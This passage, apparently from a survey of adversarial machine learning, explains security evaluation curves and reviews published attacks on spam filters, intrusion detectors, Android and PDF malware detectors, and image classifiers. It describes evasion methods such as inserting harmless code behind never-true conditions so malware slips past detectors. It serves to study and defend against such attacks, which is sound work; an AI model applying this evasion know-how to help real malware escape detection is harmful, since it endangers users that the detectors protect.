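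This can matter a lot in the intrusion case, where 205 malicious packets represent all the intrusions that the detector might face. If a detector catches 164 of them, or 80 percent, the standard error of that estimate would be almost three percentage points even if the packets were a random sample of real intrusions, so small differences between two detectors could be due to chance. The packets are not a random sample, because they come from a public collection of known intrusions, which may differ from what an attacker would try against a particular company.

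Averaging over several splits of the same data does not solve this problem. The main alternative, a mathematical analysis like Laskov and Kloft's bound on poisoning, requires a complete model of the problem and of the attacker's behaviour. A designer who has data from a second source can at least repeat the evaluation on it and check whether the same classifier still performs best.

### Feature vectors that match no working program

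The procedure modifies feature vectors, whereas real attackers modify objects such as emails, packets and programs. Researchers call the set of possible feature vectors the feature space and the set of real objects the problem space. The feature mapping turns each object into a feature vector. Finding an object with a desired feature vector is the inverse feature-mapping problem, and such an object may not exist.

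The difficulty depends on the features. If a spam filter records only which words are present, a spammer can change a feature by adding the matching word to the message. *REPLICANT* (2026) explains that in Android malware detection, adding a feature means adding the corresponding code or permission to the app, and removing one may break something the malware needs. For a system that identifies people by face and fingerprint, Biggio and colleagues replaced an impostor's fingerprint score with a genuine user's score instead of making fake fingerprints. This assumes a perfect fake, which they acknowledged may be too pessimistic.

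The most detailed statement of the objection comes from Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. They require anyone simulating an attack to specify four things:

- which changes to the object the attacker can make
- which behaviour the changed object must preserve
- how the object can remain plausible to a person who inspects it
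- which automatic processing, such as the removal of unused code, the changes must survive

Meeting these requirements usually alters other features too. An attacker who wants to add one function call to a program may also have to add the call's parameters and the libraries it uses. Pierazzi and colleagues call these additional changes side-effect features. If x is the original feature vector and δ is the change the attacker wants, the modified program's feature vector is x + δ + η, where η represents the side effects. The side effects can help or hurt the attacker and generally can't be calculated in advance.

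They also proved that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack succeeds within the limits that real objects impose on features. If the attacker can also turn every permitted feature change into a real object without side effects, such a feature-space attack guarantees that a real attack exists.

The first result means that the feature-space curve is a lower bound on the classifier's performance against real attacks. Any real attack that changes at most b features, counting side effects, is also a feature-space attack with budget b, so the best feature-space attack does at least as much damage. If a classifier holds up against the best feature-space attack at budget b, it will also hold up against real attacks within that budget.

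The guarantee fails if real attackers can change more than b features. Pierazzi and colleagues demonstrated this on DREBIN, a linear SVM that detects Android malware, and on Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Their attack takes working code from harmless apps and inserts it into malware. The inserted code is placed behind conditions that are always false, but that automatic analysis has difficulty recognising as false, so it never runs and the malware's behaviour does not change.

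They collected about 170,000 apps and attacked the malware that each detector caught, which was 5,330 apps for DREBIN and 4,108 for Sec-SVM. They produced an evasive version of every app against both detectors, except where their code-analysis software failed. Sec-SVM forced them to add more features, but this took little extra effort because each piece of code brings many features with it. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds. The apps that evaded Sec-SVM differed little from those that evaded DREBIN in size and other general statistics. The researchers concluded that measuring the attacker's effort by changes to features had overestimated Sec-SVM's robustness.

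The range of attack strengths that matters depends on the attacker's tools. Pierazzi and colleagues report that an earlier method of altering Android malware broke apps after about ten modifications on average, while evading Sec-SVM took more than 50. An attacker using the earlier method probably couldn't change 50 features and keep the app working, but attacks that transplanted code routinely did.

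### Making feature-space attacks more realistic

One response is to allow only feature changes that could be made to a real object. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, did this for malicious PDF files, using the number of times each keyword appears as features. Removing an embedded object can corrupt a PDF, while adding one is easy, so they let the simulated attacker only increase the counts. For features that are harder to map back to a real object, they suggested modifying the object at each step of the attack to bring its features as close as possible to the desired ones.

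Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, tested whether feature-space attacks can stand in for real ones. They repeatedly retrained PDF malware detectors on samples from a feature-space attack, then attacked the detectors with EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real PDF files and checks that the results still behave maliciously. For comparison, they also retrained the detectors on EvadeML's own samples. If the feature-space attack exploited the same weaknesses as EvadeML, both kinds of retraining should work about equally well. The table shows the share of 100 malicious files that EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

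| Detector | No retraining | Retrained on feature-space attacks | Retrained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (file structure) | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost (file structure) | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate (file content) | 2% | 100% | 96% |

The feature-space attack was a good substitute for attacks on real files when the detector used file content, but a poor one for the two detectors that use file structure. Tong and colleagues then identified conserved features, which an attacker cannot change without breaking the malware, and barred the simulated attacker from changing them. With this restriction, feature-space retraining also became effective for the detectors that use file structure. Detectors retrained on the restricted attack resisted all the attacks well, whereas those retrained on EvadeML remained vulnerable to other attacks on real files.

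These experiments are about training, so they give only indirect evidence about security evaluation curves. A feature-space attack could produce poor training samples even if curves built with it rank two detectors correctly.

Results from other applications are also mixed. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, trained models on unrealistic attack samples and tested them against realistic attacks. The training protected a detector of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) but gave text classifiers and malware detectors little or no protection. For malware, the unrealistic attacks changed the features in different directions from the realistic ones, and by much less.

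The argument for feature-space attacks is partly that they take less time and effort. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long as feature-space attacks. The largest gap was for malware, where an attack on real files took 45.3 seconds per sample and a standard feature-space attack took 0.002 seconds. At those speeds, modifying 5,000 files for a single point on the curve takes 63 hours with real files and 10 seconds with feature vectors. Realistic attacks also have to be designed separately for each application. According to *CaFA* (2025), a paper on attacks on tabular data, no known technique generates attacks on real objects across different domains.

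Some researchers therefore combine the two approaches. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) finds changes in the feature space and uses an approximate inverse of the feature mapping to carry them over to real programs. A designer could similarly draw the whole security evaluation curve with feature vectors, then build real objects for a few budgets to check whether the attack samples still work.

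*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proposes changing the features instead. Attackers can alter almost any feature a detector reads from a program's file by adding useless content, so the paper argues that experts should choose features with this in mind. A monotonic detector can use such features. Its score never falls when a program gains features, so adding harmless code never helps the attacker. This protection can reduce accuracy. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a monotonic detector for Windows malware that had many false positives and a detection rate 13 percent lower on average.

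## What the curves showed that accuracy without an attack hid

Two spam filters that catch ordinary spam equally well can perform very differently once spammers respond to them. Suppose linear filters A and B both give three spam messages scores of 0.8, 2.5 and 3.2, and both treat a message as legitimate if its score is below 0. Both filters catch all three messages. Filter A has three good words, with weights of -2, -1 and -0.5, while filter B has a long list of good words, each with a weight of -0.5.

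The spammer adds the best words first. Against filter A, one word lowers a message's score by 2, two words by 3 and three words by 3.5. Against filter B, each word lowers the score by 0.5. The table shows the share of the three messages that each filter still catches.

| Words added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 100% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
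| Filter B | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

On average, the spammer has to add two words per message to evade filter A and five to evade filter B. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) uses this average, called the hardness of evasion, as its measure of security. It equals the sum of the detection rates in a filter's row, because a message that needs six added words to get through is caught at six budgets, from 0 to 5. It is therefore the area under the security evaluation curve, provided the curve extends to a budget at which the filter catches nothing.

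The average doesn't show the shape of the curve. Filter B's average of five comes from three messages that need two, six and seven words. A spammer satisfied with getting a third of the messages through needs only two words against filter B, one more than against filter A.

### Why changing the heaviest words first is the worst case

The spammer in this example uses the greedy attack that Biggio and colleagues ran on their spam filters, which changes the words with the largest absolute weights first. In a linear filter, each useful addition or disguise of a word lowers the score by the absolute value of that word's weight, whatever else the message contains. With a budget of b words, the spammer therefore lowers the score most by making the b useful changes with the largest absolute weights.

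The same argument shows that the greedy attack uses as few changes as possible. If the b heaviest changes do not get a message through, no other b changes will. The resulting curve therefore shows the worst case at every budget. Most classifiers are not linear, and for them a simulated attack may miss the most damaging changes.

The argument holds only if every change uses the same amount of the budget. Suppose disguising a word uses 3 units and lowers the score by 1.2, while adding a good word uses 1 unit and lowers it by 0.5. A spammer with 3 units should add three good words, which lowers the score by 1.5, even though the disguised word has the largest weight. The attacker must also be able to change each feature without affecting the others. Features that the attacker can't change don't affect the argument, because the attack can skip them. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*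 (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) skips such features in its simulated attack on Android apps. The attacker never removes anything from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and the permissions it needs, because removing a permission could stop the malware from working.

The attacker also has to know the classifier's weights. Zhang et al. and Demontis et al. also simulated an attacker who doesn't know them and instead collects similar data, trains a substitute classifier on it, and runs the attack on the substitute.

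### Breaking ties

Biggio and colleagues compared eight filters on the TREC 2007 emails. They used a linear SVM and a logistic regression filter at each of four vocabulary sizes (1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words). They chose the words by information gain, which measures how much the presence or absence of a word helps predict whether a message is spam.

With no words changed, the eight filters had almost the same AUC10%. A designer with only this result might well choose a small vocabulary because it takes less memory. Under attack, the filters' AUC10% fell at very different rates, and logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best at every attack strength.

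AUC10% reached zero for all eight filters, including the winning one, once a spammer who knew the weights could change between 30 and 50 words. At that point, even an operator willing to block 10 percent of legitimate mail would catch no spam, because every modified spam message scores lower than the most spam-like tenth of legitimate messages.

A larger vocabulary also gives the spammer more words to choose from, so it helps the filter only if training spreads the evidence over more words and each one counts for less. The SVM with 20,000 words did worse than logistic regression with the same vocabulary, so vocabulary size cannot be the whole explanation.

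Zhang and colleagues studied the effect of the vocabulary directly. Designers often use feature selection, which keeps only the most useful features, to make a classifier faster. Several earlier studies had found that this can make evasion easier even when accuracy stays the same. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* suggests one reason is that attackers can replace one feature with another that does the same job. In its example, a Unix user can copy a file with either "cp" or "cat", so a detector of malicious scripts that has learned only one of the two is easy to evade.

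The experiment on spam compared two ways of choosing words for a linear SVM, starting from 500 candidates. The traditional method adds one word at a time, always the one that gives the best accuracy in cross-validation. The alternative adds the word that maximizes

G + λS,

where G is the accuracy without an attack, S is the hardness of evasion and λ sets how much security counts. To calculate S, the designer has to attack a newly trained classifier for every candidate word at every step, which takes much more computing time. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment five times, with 2,500 training and 2,500 test emails each time. They plotted the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1 percent for budgets of 0 to 20 words.

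With no attack, there was no statistically significant difference between the two methods for vocabularies of 100, 200, 300 or 400 words. Once the spammer could change any words, the alternative method did significantly better. It also did better when the spammer did not know the weights and attacked a substitute filter trained on only 500 emails. Even so, a spammer with a substitute filter could get almost any message through by changing up to 20 words, if they knew which words the real filter used.

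The results were less clear for malicious PDF files, where the detector was a nonlinear SVM and the attacker could only add keywords. The average detection rate under attack was usually higher with the alternative method, but it varied a lot across the ten repetitions. Few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker had perfect knowledge.

When two classifiers are equally accurate without an attack, a designer should nearly always choose the more secure one, because doing so loses no accuracy. The exceptions are when the more secure classifier is too slow for its purpose, when its advantage appears only at attack strengths that no attacker could reach, or when the gap between the curves is no larger than the variation between repetitions, as it often was for the PDF files.

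### Reversing a ranking

Biggio and colleagues' intrusion detector is a one-class SVM, an SVM that trains on normal traffic only. It gives a packet x the score

f(x) = Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) − ρ

and accepts it as normal if the score is at least 0. The sum runs over the training packets xᵢ. αᵢ is the weight that the learning algorithm gives to a training packet, ρ is a constant, and ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the two packets' feature vectors. The designer chooses γ, which determines how quickly a training packet's influence fades with distance. At a distance of 3, for example, the exponential term is 0.91 if γ is 0.01 but only 0.011 if γ is 0.5.

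Without poisoning, γ = 0.5 gave a slightly higher AUC10% than γ = 0.01, so it looks better in ordinary testing. But when the attacker added attack samples to the training data, AUC10% with γ = 0.5 dropped suddenly, and it fell below that with γ = 0.01 at a poisoning share of only about 1 percent. With γ = 0.01, performance hardly changed until the share exceeded 30 percent, and it declined only slightly after that.

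The cause is the shape of the score function. The attack samples lie far from normal traffic. When γ is large, the score has a narrow peak around each training packet, including each attack sample. An intrusion that resembles an attack sample lies near one of these peaks, so it gets a fairly high score. When γ is small, many training packets affect the score at any point, so the score function is much smoother and stays low where the attack samples are.

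The attack samples copy the test intrusions exactly, so every copied intrusion lies on a peak, which makes this attack particularly harmful to a detector with narrow peaks. An attacker with only a rough idea of the later intrusions would probably do less damage to the detector with γ = 0.5. Biggio and colleagues tested only two values of γ, which they chose because the contrast makes their point clearly. A value between them might have done better than either.

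When two curves cross, the designer should change classifiers only if real attackers can reach the attack strength where they cross. Biggio and colleagues recommend γ = 0.01 unless an attacker can't realistically supply more than 1 percent of the training data. In their data, the web server received about 1.7 million legitimate packets in five days, so collecting 20,000 takes about 85 minutes on average. To make up 1 percent of the training set, an attacker has to send about 200 packets in that time, or one every 25 seconds. That is easy, so the designer should choose γ = 0.01. If the curves had crossed at 40 percent, the attacker would have needed more than 13,000 packets in the same 85 minutes, and γ = 0.5 would have been a defensible choice.

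Jorgensen and colleagues' spam filter with word groups is a similar case. It already outperforms logistic regression when a spammer adds 40 words to a message, which takes almost no effort, so a designer who expects good word attacks should prefer it.

### Finding sudden drops

Demontis and colleagues tested DREBIN, the linear SVM for detecting Android malware that Pierazzi and colleagues later attacked. Each feature records whether an app contains a particular item, such as a permission, system call or network address. Demontis and colleagues used 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps, kept the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features, and averaged the results over ten random splits. They measured the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

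DREBIN detected malware well when there was no attack. When an attacker who knew the weights could change just two features, its detection rate dropped to 60 percent. Many of the most useful changes were trivial, such as requesting an extra permission or declaring that the app uses a touchscreen, neither of which affects what the malware does.

Testing the detectors only on obfuscated apps would have missed this weakness. Demontis and colleagues also ran about 1,500 malicious apps through DexGuard, a commercial tool that scrambles an app's code to make it harder to copy or analyse. They tried seven combinations of its techniques, including encrypting most of the app's code. Under every combination, each detector still caught at least 90 percent of the apps at a false positive rate of 1 percent. DexGuard changes far more of an app than the greedy attack does, but it doesn't target the features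 DREBIN relies on, and it leaves the manifest mostly intact.

A sudden drop in performance at a budget that any attacker can reach is a reason to reject a classifier, however accurate it is without an attack. The designer then has to check whether another classifier withstands stronger attacks. If all the candidates fail within the attacker's reach, as the eight spam filters did, choosing among them is not enough. Demontis and colleagues found a similar limit when they simulated an attacker who copies the typical features of harmless apps. After many changes, the malicious apps had nearly the same feature vectors as the harmless ones, so no learning algorithm could separate them. In that case, the designer needs features that are harder to manipulate.

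Biggio and colleagues' third experiment tested a system that checks a person's face and fingerprint. It compared separate conditions instead of gradually increasing the attack strength, so it cannot show the strength at which performance drops. At a threshold where the system wrongly accepted 0.1 percent of impostors without an attack, it accepted about 10 percent of those with a perfect copy of the target's face and about 70 percent of those with a perfect copy of the target's fingerprint. This contradicts the common belief that an impostor has to fake both traits to fool such a system.

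### Spreading the weights evenly

DREBIN fails after two changes because a few of its weights are very large. If the largest absolute weight in a linear classifier is w, then b changes can lower the score by at most b × w. An attacker therefore needs at least s/w changes to get a message or app with a score of s through. In the example, a message with a score of 3.2 needs at least seven changes to get past filter B (3.2/0.5 = 6.4). The minimum for filter A is only two (3.2/2 = 1.6), but the message actually needs three because the second and third good words have smaller weights.

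By 2006, spreading weight more evenly across features was already a common way to make classifiers robust, though Globerson and Roweis criticized it that year as too generic for any particular task. In *Multiple classifier systems under attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) studied one way to spread the weight in spam filters, which was to train many linear classifiers, each on a random part of the data, and combine them.

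Demontis and colleagues limited the weights directly in their detector, Sec-SVM, which is trained like an ordinary SVM except that each weight must stay between a lower and an upper bound. They compared it with DREBIN and with MCS-SVM, which averages 50 SVMs, each trained on a random 80 percent of the apps and 50 percent of the features. The largest absolute weight was about 2.5 for DREBIN, 1 for MCS-SVM and 0.5 for Sec-SVM. These figures are comparable because all the SVMs learn with the same objective, which penalizes any training example less than 1 unit on the correct side of the threshold.

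An attacker with perfect knowledge had to change 15 features to reduce Sec-SVM's detection rate to 60 percent, compared with two for DREBIN. That is 7.5 times as many, while the largest weights alone would suggest a ratio of about five. The difference may be partly because Sec-SVM gives smaller weights to features typical of harmless apps than to features typical of malware. The attacker therefore gains less by adding harmless features and has to remove suspicious ones, which is more likely to break the app.

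Fifteen features is still not many for an attacker who transplants code, as Pierazzi and colleagues did.

An evenly weighted classifier also takes more memory and time to run, because it has to use thousands of features. A sparse classifier saves both by giving most features a weight of zero, but an attacker can then succeed with a few changes. Demontis (2018), in *Securing Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, examined this trade-off for systems with limited hardware, such as detectors that run on a phone.

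Measuring how even a classifier's weights are does not appear to be a substitute for simulating attacks. Weight evenness is 1 if all the weights have the same absolute value and 0 if only one of them is nonzero. For the good words alone, it is 0.57 for filter A and 1 for filter B. Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers on 200 samples each and found almost no correlation between weight evenness and the hardness of evasion.

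They suggest that weight evenness fails as a measure because it uses no information about the data except the weights. A filter with perfectly even weights is still easy to evade if most spam scores just above the threshold. In the example, a spam message with a score of 0.3 would get past filter B with a single word. Another possible reason is that the 200 classifiers all came from ordinary training, so their evenness may not have varied much. The result therefore doesn't contradict the Sec-SVM experiment, where Demontis and colleagues deliberately made the weights much more even than an ordinary SVM's. But it means that a designer can't use weight evenness in place of the curve.

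### Trading accuracy for security

Without an attack, MCS-SVM was the best detector, with a detection rate of more than 96 percent, followed by DREBIN and Sec-SVM, which were only slightly worse. Demontis and colleagues also trained a version of Sec-SVM that used only features from the manifest, which the simulated attacker could add but not remove. It performed much worse without an attack, so restricting a detector to features that are difficult to manipulate can reduce accuracy far more than limiting the weights did.

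A designer who tunes a classifier has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Demontis and colleagues chose Sec-SVM's bounds by maximizing

A + λS,

where A is the detection rate without an attack and S is the average detection rate over a range of budgets, that is, the average height of the security evaluation curve. They set λ to 0.01. With this value, giving up 1 percentage point of clean detection pays off only if it raises the average detection rate under attack by more than 100 points, which is impossible. Security therefore decided the choice only between settings whose clean detection rates were less than a point apart.

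Zhang and colleagues used the largest λ for which feature selection reduced the clean detection rate by at most 1 percent. A designer can apply this rule without deciding how many points of accuracy a unit of security is worth, but setting the acceptable loss at 1 percent is still a judgement about how often attacks will happen.

A simple calculation makes that judgement explicit. Suppose a share q of the inputs comes from attackers who use the full budget b, and the rest are unaffected. If D(b) is the classifier's accuracy at budget b, its overall accuracy is

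(1 − q) D(0) + q D(b).

At a budget of 3, the two invented classifiers from the first section, C1 and C2, have overall accuracies of 92 − 6q percent and 96 − 26q percent, so C1 is more accurate when q is more than 0.2. The table gives this threshold for other budgets.

| Attack strength | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs under attack above which C1 is better | 80% | 20% | 10% | 8% |

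A designer who expects attackers to stop at a budget of 2 should therefore keep C2 unless most inputs are under attack, while one who expects a budget of 5 should switch to C1 even if attacks are fairly rare. Past data may underestimate q, because more spammers will add words if two are enough to beat the new filter.

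## How the curve became robust accuracy against epsilon

The greedy attack on spam filters relies on each word having one fixed weight. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of a change depends on the rest of the input, so the attack has no single list of weights to work through. Around 2013, some researchers therefore expected nonlinear classifiers to resist evasion. Šrndić and Laskov tested a nonlinear SVM that detects malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025 percent of the files past it. Biggio and Roli recall that this result made them wonder what an attack designed for nonlinear classifiers would achieve.

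### Following the gradient

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, built such an attack from the gradient of the classifier's score. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per feature, that gives how quickly the score rises as each feature increases. The attack repeats two steps until the score barely falls any more:

1. Change the sample slightly in the direction that lowers the score fastest.
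2. If the sample is now further from the original than the budget allows, move it back to the edge of the permitted range.

The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, whatever the input. For other classifiers, the attack recalculates the gradient at every step.

They first illustrated the attack at a single budget, on one image of a handwritten 3, using a linear SVM trained to tell 3s from 7s. The budget allowed a total grey-level change of 5,000 across all 784 pixels, enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white. The SVM classified the altered image as a 7, although it hardly looked like one.

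Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, with counts of about 100 keywords as features, and let the attacker add keywords but not remove them. They plotted the share of malicious files that the detector missed, at a false positive rate of 0.5 percent, against the maximum number of added keywords, from 0 to 50. This is a security evaluation curve that plots the detector's errors instead of its performance, so it rises as the detector does worse.

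The linear SVM missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 keyword additions. Its gradient never changes, so the attacker kept adding the same keyword, usually "Linearized", which occurs mainly in harmless files. The nonlinear SVM was harder to evade. An attacker who did not know the detector's parameters and trained a substitute on only 100 files did almost as well as one who knew everything.

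In the first curves, neural networks looked much more robust than either SVM, mostly because the attack worked poorly on them. Their score functions were nearly flat around many malicious files, so the gradient gave the attack no direction to follow. When the researchers added a term that pulled each sample towards known harmless files, many more files evaded detection.

### Average distances in place of a curve

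Biggio and colleagues presented their paper in September 2013. That December, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that tiny changes to an image could make a deep network misclassify it. They were studying what networks learn, not how attackers behave. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues had expected that changing a network's answer would require visible changes to the object or its background.

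Given an image x and a chosen wrong label, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r, in Euclidean distance, that would make the network assign that label to x + r while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Because this problem is too hard to solve exactly, they minimized a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's error, measured with the chosen label as the target, and searched for a suitable weighting. They called the resulting images adversarial examples, a term still in use.

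"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported the average distortion needed to reduce each handwritten-digit classifier's accuracy to zero, where distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel.

| Classifier | Test error | Average smallest distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty on weights | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, moderate penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, very strong penalty | 20% | 0.14 |
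| Neural network, two layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Neural network, two layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Linear classifier on learned features | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The linear classifier with the weakest penalty made more than four times as many errors as either neural network, but about the same amount of distortion defeated it. The least accurate classifier took the most distortion to defeat. Random noise was far less harmful. At a standard deviation of 0.1, which is larger than the distortion that defeated either neural network, it caused no errors in either one.

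Like Lowd and Meek, Szegedy and colleagues fixed the damage and reported the attack budget needed to cause it. Other researchers then judged defences by that budget. *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed a new kind of network and cited the significantly higher distortion of adversarial examples against it as evidence of its robustness.

Like the hardness of evasion, this average hides how the distances vary. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier get input x wrong, with d(x) = 0 if it is already wrong. The curve, in the form that Scionis and colleagues use, is

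ρ(ε) = share of inputs with d(x) > ε.

ρ(0) is clean accuracy, and ρ(ε) is robust accuracy at epsilon. It is the same calculation as for Dalvi and colleagues' spam, except that it counts the inputs that the attacker fails to get wrong.

Suppose a classifier has distances of 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.10 on five images. Four of the five exceed 0, so clean accuracy is 80 percent. Two exceed 0.03, so robust accuracy at an epsilon of 0.03 is 40 percent. A second classifier has distances of 0, 0.045, 0.045, 0.045 and 0.045.

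| Epsilon | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Second classifier | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Both classifiers have an average distance of 0.036 and the same clean accuracy. The second is twice as accurate as the first at an epsilon of 0.03 but useless at 0.05.

### Error at a chosen epsilon

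Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fixed the budget instead. Their fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by exactly epsilon, up or down, whichever increases the network's error:

x + ε sign(∇J).

J is the error that the network minimizes in training, and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The method needs only one gradient per image, so it is much faster than Szegedy and colleagues' search. Epsilon is now the largest change to any single pixel, called the L∞ or max-norm distance.

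Small changes to every pixel can add up to a large effect. Suppose a linear classifier gives each of 100 pixels a weight of 0.02 or −0.02, and an image has a score of 0.5. An attacker who changes pixels from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, has to change at least 25 of them to bring the score down to 0, but an attacker who changes all 100 has to change each by only 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave largely like linear classifiers with thousands of inputs.

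On handwritten digits with an epsilon of 0.25, the method caused an error rate of 99.9 percent in a simple linear classifier and 89.4 percent in a neural network. Training a larger version of the network on both clean and attacked images reduced its error rate to 17.9 percent. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, another network got 87 percent wrong at an epsilon of 0.1. Each of these figures was measured at one epsilon, so it gives a single point on a curve. The paper did vary epsilon for one image of a 4, plotting the network's score for each digit, and found that the network's wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range of epsilon.

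Later researchers plotted the error rate over whole test sets. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that, for small epsilon, the error of many networks grew roughly in proportion to epsilon raised to a power between 0.9 and 1.2. With a power of 1, doubling epsilon doubles the error. Accuracy therefore starts to fall as soon as epsilon rises above zero, so some images are vulnerable at even the smallest budgets.

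Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, chose an epsilon before training. Their method looks for the network parameters θ that minimize the average of

max L(θ, x + δ, y),

where L is the network's error on an image x with the correct label y, and the maximum is over all perturbations δ within epsilon. In practice, they approximated the maximum with projected gradient descent, which takes small gradient steps and moves the image back whenever it leaves the permitted range. Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors had worked in much the same way.

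"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports results for a digit classifier trained with an epsilon of 0.3 and a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with an epsilon of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. The digit classifier's accuracy fell from 98.8 percent on clean images to 89.3 percent under the strongest attack tried at its training epsilon. The CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell from 87.3 to 45.8 percent.

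They then attacked the same two networks at other epsilons and plotted the results. At smaller epsilons, accuracy was the same or higher than at the training epsilon. For the digit classifier, it dropped sharply just above 0.3. The network had learned to resist the attack it trained on and little beyond it, which a reader could not tell from the 89.3 percent figure alone.

### Computing the whole curve

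Szegedy and colleagues used a minimum-norm attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error on each input. Goodfellow's and Mądry's methods are fixed-budget attacks, which search for the most damaging perturbation within a given epsilon.

In the example, one minimum-norm run on each image produces all five distances, and the tester can then read off ρ at any epsilon without another attack. A fixed-budget attack at 0.03 shows only that two of the five images survive, and finding the next point takes the computing time of another run on every image.

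*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends plotting accuracy against the budget and extending the horizontal axis until accuracy reaches zero. For fixed-budget attacks, it also describes a search for the smallest epsilon at which the attack succeeds on each image. The tester tries a smaller epsilon after a success and a larger one after a failure, which takes about five runs for 20 evenly spaced budgets instead of 20. The search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one epsilon also succeeds at every larger one, which is true of a perfect attack but not always of a real one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used this kind of search to draw accuracy curves for many attacks and defences, because results at a few chosen epsilons may not fully reflect how a defence behaves.

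Some newer minimum-norm attacks combine the two approaches. Scionis and colleagues adapted a fixed-budget attack so that it shrinks the budget after each success and expands it after each failure, in a single run. They compared their minimum-norm attacks with AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks that gives one point on the curve per run. To draw AutoAttack's curve, they ran it at ten budgets for each classifier and joined the points with straight lines.

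An attack may miss the smallest perturbation, so the distance it finds is either correct or too large. A measured curve therefore lies on or above the worst-case curve.

Biggio and Roli object to using minimum-norm attacks for security evaluation. They argue that such attacks give guarantees only against an average level of perturbation, whereas increasing the perturbation budget step by step gives a worst-case bound at each level. The criticism is fair for the average distance, which Szegedy and colleagues reported, but not for the full set of distances, which determines ρ at every epsilon.

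A stronger objection is that a minimally changed sample, like the example spam message that got through after two changes, may fail if the threshold or the classifier differs slightly from the one the attacker studied. A real attacker would therefore often use the rest of the budget. Minimum-norm distances don't measure how well such an attacker would do, so a designer who expects the threshold or the classifier to change should also run fixed-budget attacks that aim for confident errors.

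### A robot's eyes

Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) applied the older plot to deep learning in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* They attacked the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that learns to recognise objects from a human teacher. A deep network with fixed parameters turns each image into 4,096 features, and a small classifier learns to recognise the objects from those features. The researchers extended the 2013 gradient attack to more than two classes and plotted recognition accuracy against the largest permitted Euclidean distance from the original image.

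They compared three SVMs as the final classifier. A linear and a nonlinear SVM lost accuracy at similar rates. The third was a nonlinear SVM that rejects an image as suspicious if no class has a positive score, which tends to happen when the features are far from all the training data. A robot could send rejected images to its human teacher for labelling.

Melis and colleagues concluded that rejection greatly improved security in most cases. Biggio and Roli, who had both worked on the study, were later more cautious about attacks that aim at a particular wrong object. They wrote that rejection was effective only at low perturbations and caused some extra errors when there was no attack. At larger budgets, an altered image of a detergent bottle, for example, still looked like a detergent bottle but produced the same kind of features as a real cup, so no classifier that uses only those features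 can tell the two apart.

Melis and colleagues changed images by a Euclidean distance of 10, first at random and then with an adversarial attack. The random changes moved the 4,096 features used by the top classifier by 0.022 on average, and the attack moved them by 2.386, more than 100 times as far. Retraining only the top classifier therefore can't fix the features' sensitivity to the attack.

The SVM with rejection even became more accurate at first as the budget increased. ρ can't rise with the budget, because an attacker with a larger budget can always make a smaller change or none at all. Melis and colleagues thought the accuracy rose probably because even slightly altered images landed far from the training data, where the SVM rejected them. Their simulated attacker altered every image anyway, without taking the rejection rule into account.

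### Curves with a guarantee

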